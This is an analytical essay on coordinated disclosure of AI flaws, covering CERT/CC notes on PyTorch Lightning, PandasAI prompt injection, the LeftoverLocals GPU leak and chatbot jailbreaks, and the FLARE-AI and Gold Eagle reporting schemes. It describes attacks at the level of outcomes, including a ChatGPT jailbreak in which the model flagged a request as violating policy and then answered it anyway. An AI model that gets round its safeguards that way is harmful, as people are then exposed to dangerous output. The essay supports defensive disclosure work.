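The easiest cases are ordinary bugs in AI libraries. On 3 April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published VU#252619, about several vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks. They affected version 2.4.0 and earlier, so users could check their version number to see whether they were affected. The vulnerabilities involved deserialization, in which a program turns stored data back into working objects. A program that does this carelessly may run code hidden in a malicious file. The same mistake could occur in other software, but it is a particular problem in machine learning because developers often download one another's models as files.

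A note from 11 February 2025, VU#148244, is less clear-cut. It concerns PandasAI, a library that lets people ask questions about tables of data in everyday language. An attacker could use prompt injection to make it run any Python code, which could give them control of the machine. This is a conventional kind of damage caused by an attack specific to AI. Nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every misleading instruction, but a library's developers can limit what code it will run for the model, so a vulnerability like this can still go through the normal process.

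The hardware case involved more companies. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found that some graphics processors let one program read data that another had left in the chip's local memory. Language models commonly run on such chips. *LeftoverLocals* reports that on one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each query to a model with 7 billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

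CERT/CC began contacting the manufacturers on 11 September 2023, when AISIRT was weeks old. It published vulnerability note VU#446598, with the identifier CVE-2023-4969, 127 days later, on 16 January 2024. The note listed AMD, Apple and Qualcomm as affected. SC Media reported that some Imagination Technologies chips were also affected, that Nvidia and Arm chips were not, and that Intel had not responded, though Trail of Bits had tested at least one Intel chip and found no leak. Apple said its newer A17 and M3 processors had fixes.

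AMD published a list of affected products on the same day as the note. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* rated the problem medium in severity and described a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the chip at the same time and clears its registers between them. AMD's mitigations were not due until March, so CERT/CC published before all affected customers had a remedy. Without one, developers would have had to change every program that used the memory so that it erased its data before finishing.

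CERT/CC was created to handle cases like this. Competing manufacturers each had to write their own fix, as in Manion's horizontal supply chains, and unlike with Meltdown and Spectre, a coordinator was involved months before publication. But the case is weak evidence for Touhill's claim about AI, because the chips would have leaked any program's data in the same way. The leak mattered to AI only because so many people run language models on those chips.

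### Chatbots' safeguards

Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and a jailbreak gets a chatbot to comply anyway. CERT/CC has treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, which fits its definition if a company's rules about what its chatbot may say count as a security policy. A jailbreak exploits the behaviour of the model itself, unlike the bug in PyTorch Lightning, so CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks are a harder test of Touhill's claim.

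On 30 January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reported a jailbreak of ChatGPT. CERT/CC had notified OpenAI 45 days earlier, on 16 December. When analysts tested the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their request, told them the request violated the usage policies, and then answered it. According to the note, OpenAI has mitigated the vulnerability. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked those who disclosed it and said the company was trying to make its models more robust while keeping them useful. The note has no CVE ID. Its vendor section contradicts the rest of the note by listing OpenAI's status as "unknown" and saying that no statement had arrived. Perhaps the spokesperson's statement reached CERT/CC outside VINCE.

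Apart from the missing ID, this case went much as it would have for other software, since there was one product and its owner was willing to act. Three months later, on 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published VU#667211, about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one of them: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's. The other affected all of these except Meta AI.

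CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. The first five had 50 days before publication, and X had 17. The note does not list Microsoft, the maker of Copilot, as notified. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had made statements and altered their services, but the note includes a statement only from DeepSeek and gives the status of the other six as "unknown".

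DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC for the report but disagreed with it. It said the model had made up the internal settings that some of the reported output appeared to reveal, and it classed the finding as a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC published this response, as it later published the objections of the Apache Commons maintainers. It also recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although the main text of the note includes DeepSeek among the services affected by both.

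This note also has no CVE ID, although CERT/CC could have assigned one itself. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but wrote that their success across so many products indicated a "systemic weakness". That wording is close to what its analysts had argued in 2020. A fault common to eight companies' models looks more like a general type of mistake than a defect in any one of them.

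The chipmakers responded much more fully than the chatbot companies, probably partly because chatbots run on their makers' own computers. A chatbot company can change its service overnight without telling customers or having them install anything, so it has less reason to contribute to a public advisory. An advisory can still warn organisations that rely on the safeguards, and it puts some pressure on companies that would otherwise do nothing.

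People who report AI vulnerabilities directly to the companies have little leverage, whereas CERT/CC at least sets a publication date. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, he recounts that the companies listen to his organisation's reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher has to be accepted into the programme, sign a confidentiality agreement, and get the company's consent before telling anyone else.

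### The argument for a separate system

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap*, a position paper with data from June 2025, that this approach of adapting existing processes to AI security reporting is "doomed to fail". They come from companies including IBM and Palo Alto Networks, from Germany's federal office for information security, and from universities and non-profits. They accept that the CVE system is useful for bugs in libraries such as TensorFlow, but their concern is with attacks on models.

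Bieringer and colleagues point out that most of these attacks work on nearly any model, so a report that one more model is vulnerable adds very little. They would rather collect records of which attacks people use in practice, so that developers know what to test for. CERT/CC's notes on the graphics chips and chatbots are of limited help here, since they describe what researchers found, not what attackers did to victims. But the 2025 jailbreak note was more informative than their argument would suggest. Everyone knew that chatbots could be jailbroken, but the companies learned from the note that two particular methods worked on almost all of them.

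Verification is also difficult because companies keep their models and training data secret, which may prevent outsiders from reproducing a problem. Many CVE IDs concern products whose code is also secret, however, and CERT/CC reproduced the ChatGPT jailbreak without access to the model, so the contrast Bieringer and colleagues draw with publicly available software overstates the difference. Finding the cause is harder. Bad behaviour may come from polluted training data, a model reused from another company or vulnerable code, and it may be impossible to prove which, so each team involved can say another is responsible.

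They also object that calling AI vulnerabilities cyber vulnerabilities encourages people to judge attacks by their results. Someone can steal a model by breaking into a computer and copying the file, or by asking the model enough questions to train an imitation on its answers. The owner loses the model either way, but better access controls on the file would not stop the second thief, so a report that records only the loss will not help other companies defend themselves.

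Their strongest argument is that attacks on models are too numerous for ordinary disclosure. A software bug is usually one defect with one fix, but an attack on a model can be different for every query, and researchers have dozens or even hundreds of methods for producing such attacks. Ordinary disclosure needs engineers, security staff, lawyers and press officers to work on each case, which is practical only when cases are fairly rare. CERT/CC's experience supports this. Two jailbreaks took 50 days and contact with seven companies, and produced one published reply, a process CERT/CC could not repeat for thousands of cases.

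Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that companies have time to prepare and can harden their systems against many at once. They want reporting to be easy and to reuse documents developers already write about their models, but each report should contain more information than a CVE entry. A company could protect its secrets by demonstrating the cause of an incident on a public model instead of its own. An independent third party would oversee the process. Much of this plan resembles coordinated disclosure, which also has a neutral body and a delay before publication, so calling coordinated disclosure "doomed to fail" is an exaggeration. CERT/CC could adopt batches and keep the rest of its process.

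McIlvenny has not answered the paper directly, but she made a case for the existing process in July 2026, at the launch of FLARE-AI, a website for reporting AI flaws that she had advised on. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she argued that someone who finds a problem in one model is "not looking across all the vendors" to see who else has it. CERT/CC can do that, then issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes to inform everyone affected. She compared the merging of AI and security to the earlier merging of security with industrial control systems and cloud computing. She also wanted AI researchers to learn from the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed", which leaves room for much of what Bieringer and colleagues propose.

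Checking across vendors is an advantage, because OpenAI has little reason to find out whether a ChatGPT jailbreak also works on Claude. CERT/CC provided that service in the 2025 jailbreak note, though without the CVE ID and apparently without telling Microsoft. But McIlvenny's argument doesn't cover the number of cases. She thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, and if FLARE-AI brings them in, CERT/CC's analysts will have far more cases to coordinate.

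## Reporting AI flaws beyond security vulnerabilities

FLARE-AI, the reporting website that McIlvenny advised on, takes reports of biased decisions and harmful advice as well as security vulnerabilities. CERT/CC designed its process for security, but a chatbot can give harmful advice without letting anyone break a security rule. Researchers who want one process for all these problems call them "flaws", but they define the word in different ways.

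### What is a flaw?

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour of a model that is "outside of the defined intent and scope" of its design. The intent is what the developer says the model is for. The scope is the model's stated limits, including known problems that the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. Both belong in a model card, a document that the developer publishes about the model. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. If an image generator's card says that its pictures are free of demographic bias, but the generator draws nearly every surgeon as a man, that is a flaw. If a language model's card warns that the model has no protections, hateful output alone is not a flaw.

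Under their proposed process, a finder sends the developer examples of inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. The developer checks the examples and accepts or rejects the report, and a finder who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel. CERT/CC has no such panel. It can publish both sides of a dispute but cannot rule on it. Cattell and colleagues want a panel because AI faults are often statistical. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so one miss proves little, but a reliable way past the filter is worth reporting. A finder might also choose unrepresentative examples that make a model look biased, and the developer might need to show the panel confidential data to refute them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers tried this approach at DEF CON, a hacking conference, with model cards, a statistical standard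 for reports and a panel for disputes.

Longpre and colleagues themselves use a broader definition, in which a flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or "other undesirable effects from use of the AI system". One of the works they cite for it is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), whose 34 authors include McIlvenny. The definition extends CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability from security to other kinds of harm. It does not depend on a model card, because a policy can be implicit.

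The table applies both definitions, and CERT/CC's, to three hard cases.

| Case | Flaw under the 2024 definition? | Flaw under the 2025 definition? | Vulnerability for CERT/CC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring classifier ranks women below equally qualified men | If its card promises fair treatment | Yes | Normally no |
| A chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon | If its card promises that it will refuse | Yes | Yes if the user got round a safeguard, otherwise doubtful |
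| A chatbot reproduces a private record from its training data | Yes, unless its card lists this as a known problem | Yes | Yes |

The biased classifier does not meet CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability because no one has bypassed a rule about who may do what. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a vulnerability as something that lets an attacker do what the system would not normally allow, and this case has no attacker. An employer may well have a policy against discrimination, but it is not a security policy. The classifier would meet the definition if someone had tampered with the training data to produce the bias.

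Whether the chatbot case counts as a vulnerability depends on how the user got the instructions. CERT/CC has treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. If the chatbot answers a plain request, the safeguard was missing or didn't work, which is a vulnerability only under a generous reading of "security policy".

The leaked record is the clearest of the three, since security ordinarily aims to keep private data private. In 2023, researchers found that they could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They gave OpenAI 90 days before they published, much as they would have for a software bug. The 2024 definition has a loophole for such leaks. A developer could list them in the model card as a known problem, and they would then no longer be "flaws", though CERT/CC would still consider them vulnerabilities. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by expanding the card's scope to cover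 uses that become common, whatever the developer first wrote.

The 2025 definition has no such loophole, but it is less useful for settling arguments, because people disagree about which implicit policies an AI system should follow and there may be no document to consult. Longpre and colleagues accept that deciding what to report involves value judgements that others may dispute.

### The 2025 proposals

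*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* came out of a 2024 workshop on third-party AI evaluation, at which McIlvenny spoke. Stanford, MIT and Princeton led it, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. The paper addresses a problem that two of its authors, Longpre and Appel, summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025): researchers who find a flaw often report it to nobody, or to only one company when other companies' systems have it too.

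The paper's first proposal is a standard report that would list the system, when the flaw appeared, how to reproduce it, and which policies it violates. For bad outputs, the finder would also report how often they occur, because one unfair decision by the hiring classifier, for example, could be chance.

The second proposal is for each developer to run a disclosure programme that covers safety as well as security, with a way to report anonymously and perhaps payment for good reports. Many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which researchers may need to do. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher broke the programme's rules. Some companies already make such promises. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found legal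 protection in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. A researcher checking whether several companies share a flaw would need a promise from each, and none of those promises would bind a prosecutor.

The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. It would also set a date for telling the public and handle requests for more time. CERT/CC already does most of this for security vulnerabilities. The center would mainly add coordination for flaws like the biased classifier, which CERT/CC would normally turn away.

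### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build a standard report for AI flaws and a shared way to route those reports. McIlvenny and Greg Strom, a software engineer at the SEI, helped write the FLARE-AI paper. The team compared 12 reporting systems, including CERT/CC's. Between June and August 2025, it consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including two experts from CERT/CC.

The comparison revealed five problems. Many AI researchers didn't know that the reporting channels existed, and CERT/CC was less familiar to them than to security specialists. The systems accepted different kinds of flaws and classified them in incompatible ways. They also asked for different amounts of detail, from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on one run by MITRE. Developers need to know a model's version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product, but most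 forms asked only for the model's name. Recipients seldom passed reports on, and there was little sign that AI developers shared them with competitors. Few systems advised people on reporting child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess.

The experts wanted conflicting things. Finders asked for a short form, while the organisations receiving reports asked for more detail. FLARE-AI's form tries to satisfy both by showing only the questions that apply:

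1. The user answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last one stops the report, and the website directs the user to the proper authorities.
2. The other two answers decide whether the user fills in a report on a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, meaning conditions that could lead to harm.
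3. The user identifies the system and describes the flaw and its effects. Only six fields are compulsory, out of as many as 30. The website also links to the policies of the company concerned, so that the user can check which ones the flaw may violate.
4. The software turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a text format whose labels tell other programs what each item means.
5. The user downloads the file and can stop there, since FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. Otherwise the user chooses recipients from a list on which the software has already ticked the likely ones.
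6. A report for CERT/CC goes to VINCE, its case-handling platform, through a connection that Strom helped build. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT then review it and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected.

Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about an attack on OpenAI's models. The attacker combined ordinary features of OpenAI's API to recover the secret final layer of two models, ada and babbage. The report's labels record a high severity, the steps to reproduce the attack and a plan to publish within 30 days. A program could use these labels to send the report to OpenAI and to security coordinators without anyone retyping it. But the field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a program relying on it would miss ada and babbage. Standard labels speed up routing only if finders fill them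 in correctly, and a human reviewer would still have to read the description.

There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI helps. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the problems these researchers had, such as confusing terms. The team has left it to later research to test whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

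Most of the routing was also unfinished at the launch. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, dated 1 July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the website a demonstration and said it delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. They did not name the organisations. For reports to anyone else, the website produced a file and a list of suggested recipients, and the finder had to send the report. Carnegie Mellon's account describes the VINCE connection as already built, though McIlvenny spoke of its benefits in the future tense. The team does not appear to have announced full routing since.

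### Obstacles to cross-vendor coordination

McIlvenny expects the link to VINCE to provide cross-vendor checks and CVE IDs. These will help most when the companies agree that the flaw is theirs to fix, but many have policies that exclude the flaws CERT/CC would ask them about.

Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies, and those vendors mostly welcomed reports of threats to their own property. Nine accepted reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by questioning it, and one excluded them. Three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them. One accepted reports of hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, and six excluded them. Ten accepted reports of harmful or insecure output and 12 excluded them. These numbers are small,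 and some of the policies have probably changed since the survey ended in August 2025.

Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that a full remedy may be "completely infeasible". Other vendors wrote that such behaviour was normal for a language model or that nobody could reproduce it reliably. Exclusion doesn't always mean that a company will ignore a report, since eight vendors took AI reports through a channel separate from their main programme.

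Even so, the exclusions cover the problems people seem to encounter most often. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news stories, and found that most incidents concerned unsafe content. News coverage probably exaggerates that share, since an offensive chatbot is more newsworthy than a stolen model. But there is a fair chance that a finder who reports harmful content will find that the company's policy excludes it, and CERT/CC cannot make the company act.

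Flaws with no effect on security are even harder to handle, because CERT/CC cannot give them CVE IDs under the present rules. If someone uses FLARE-AI to report the biased hiring classifier, the developer and a public database may receive the report, but CERT/CC would probably decline to coordinate it. Cattell and colleagues point out that the existing databases of AI harms neither coordinate disclosure nor give the developer a way to reply. Checking whether other vendors' systems have the same flaw would also take a lot of work. An analyst can try a jailbreak on eight chatbots in an afternoon, but showing that eight hiring systems are biased would require testing each one on a large and representative set of applications.

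CERT/CC's analysts also have a fast-growing load of other work, because AI models have become very good at finding bugs in ordinary software. Volunteers who maintain open-source programs told Cybersecurity Dive in July 2026 that AI-generated bug reports had overwhelmed them, and some of the reports were startlingly accurate. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, thinks worries about false reports are somewhat out of date, since organisations have learned to use the models to separate real bugs from false ones. But people still have far more real bugs to fix, and delay has become more dangerous because an attacker can use AI to write a working attack within minutes of a bug's discovery.

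Reports from FLARE-AI would add to this. Researchers the team consulted warned that many people might report the same flaw with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. CERT/CC would need software like this before it could offer cross-vendor checks on a large scale.

### The federal clearinghouse

The flood of bugs has also led to a new government programme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure. Its partners are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS. Under the plan described in Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), AI companies, or others using their models,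 would search software for vulnerabilities, software companies would write the fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure would install them. All of this is voluntary. On 14 July the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun collecting and prioritising vulnerabilities.

The "AI" in the clearinghouse's title refers mainly to the tools that find the bugs. Carnegie Mellon has suggested that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could be part of the clearinghouse's reporting chain. That is plausible for a bug in an AI library or a chatbot's software, but much less so for bias or bad advice, because the order concerns software vulnerabilities.

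CERT/CC seemed to have a central place at the launch, because the government chose VINCE as the system anyone could use to report to Gold Eagle. Paul Ruggiero, an editor at the SEI, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before passing them to CERT/CC for possible coordination. If that works, it would spare the analysts much of the early sorting, but they would still have to find the right people at each company and agree a date with them.

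Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to handle a programme of this size, so reports might wait weeks or months for review. She also warned that a single store of unfixed vulnerabilities would attract criminals and foreign governments. But she thought a clearinghouse that weeded out duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. She trusted CERT/CC more than the Treasury to run one, because finders and vendors have worked with CERT/CC for decades.

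Luta Security lists three industry schemes that overlap with Gold Eagle: Akrites from the Linux Foundation, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, expects most people who find flaws to keep reporting them to the software's maker first and to use the clearinghouse when a problem needs national coordination. That role would be close to the one CERT/CC already plays in cases with many vendors.

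The government has not said how long participants may keep findings to themselves before telling everyone else, which Mayer Brown lists as an open question. This matters to CERT/CC because its process ends with a public advisory, and to people who find flaws because one of the partners, the NSA, is an intelligence agency.

CERT/CC's role became less certain on 17 September, when CISA, which had sponsored VINCE since 2020, launched its own system, VINCE-NT. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, reports that VINCE-NT will replace VINCE. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, adds that active cases will move to the new system and closed ones will stay in the old one. CERT/CC was still coordinating two months later, when it published its note on Apple file names on a website that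 still linked to VINCE. But neither CISA nor the SEI appears to have explained which system now feeds Gold Eagle, or whether FLARE-AI will have to connect to VINCE-NT. If it does, a report about a biased classifier would fall outside VINCE-NT's scope, because CISA describes the system as a tool for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE ID.
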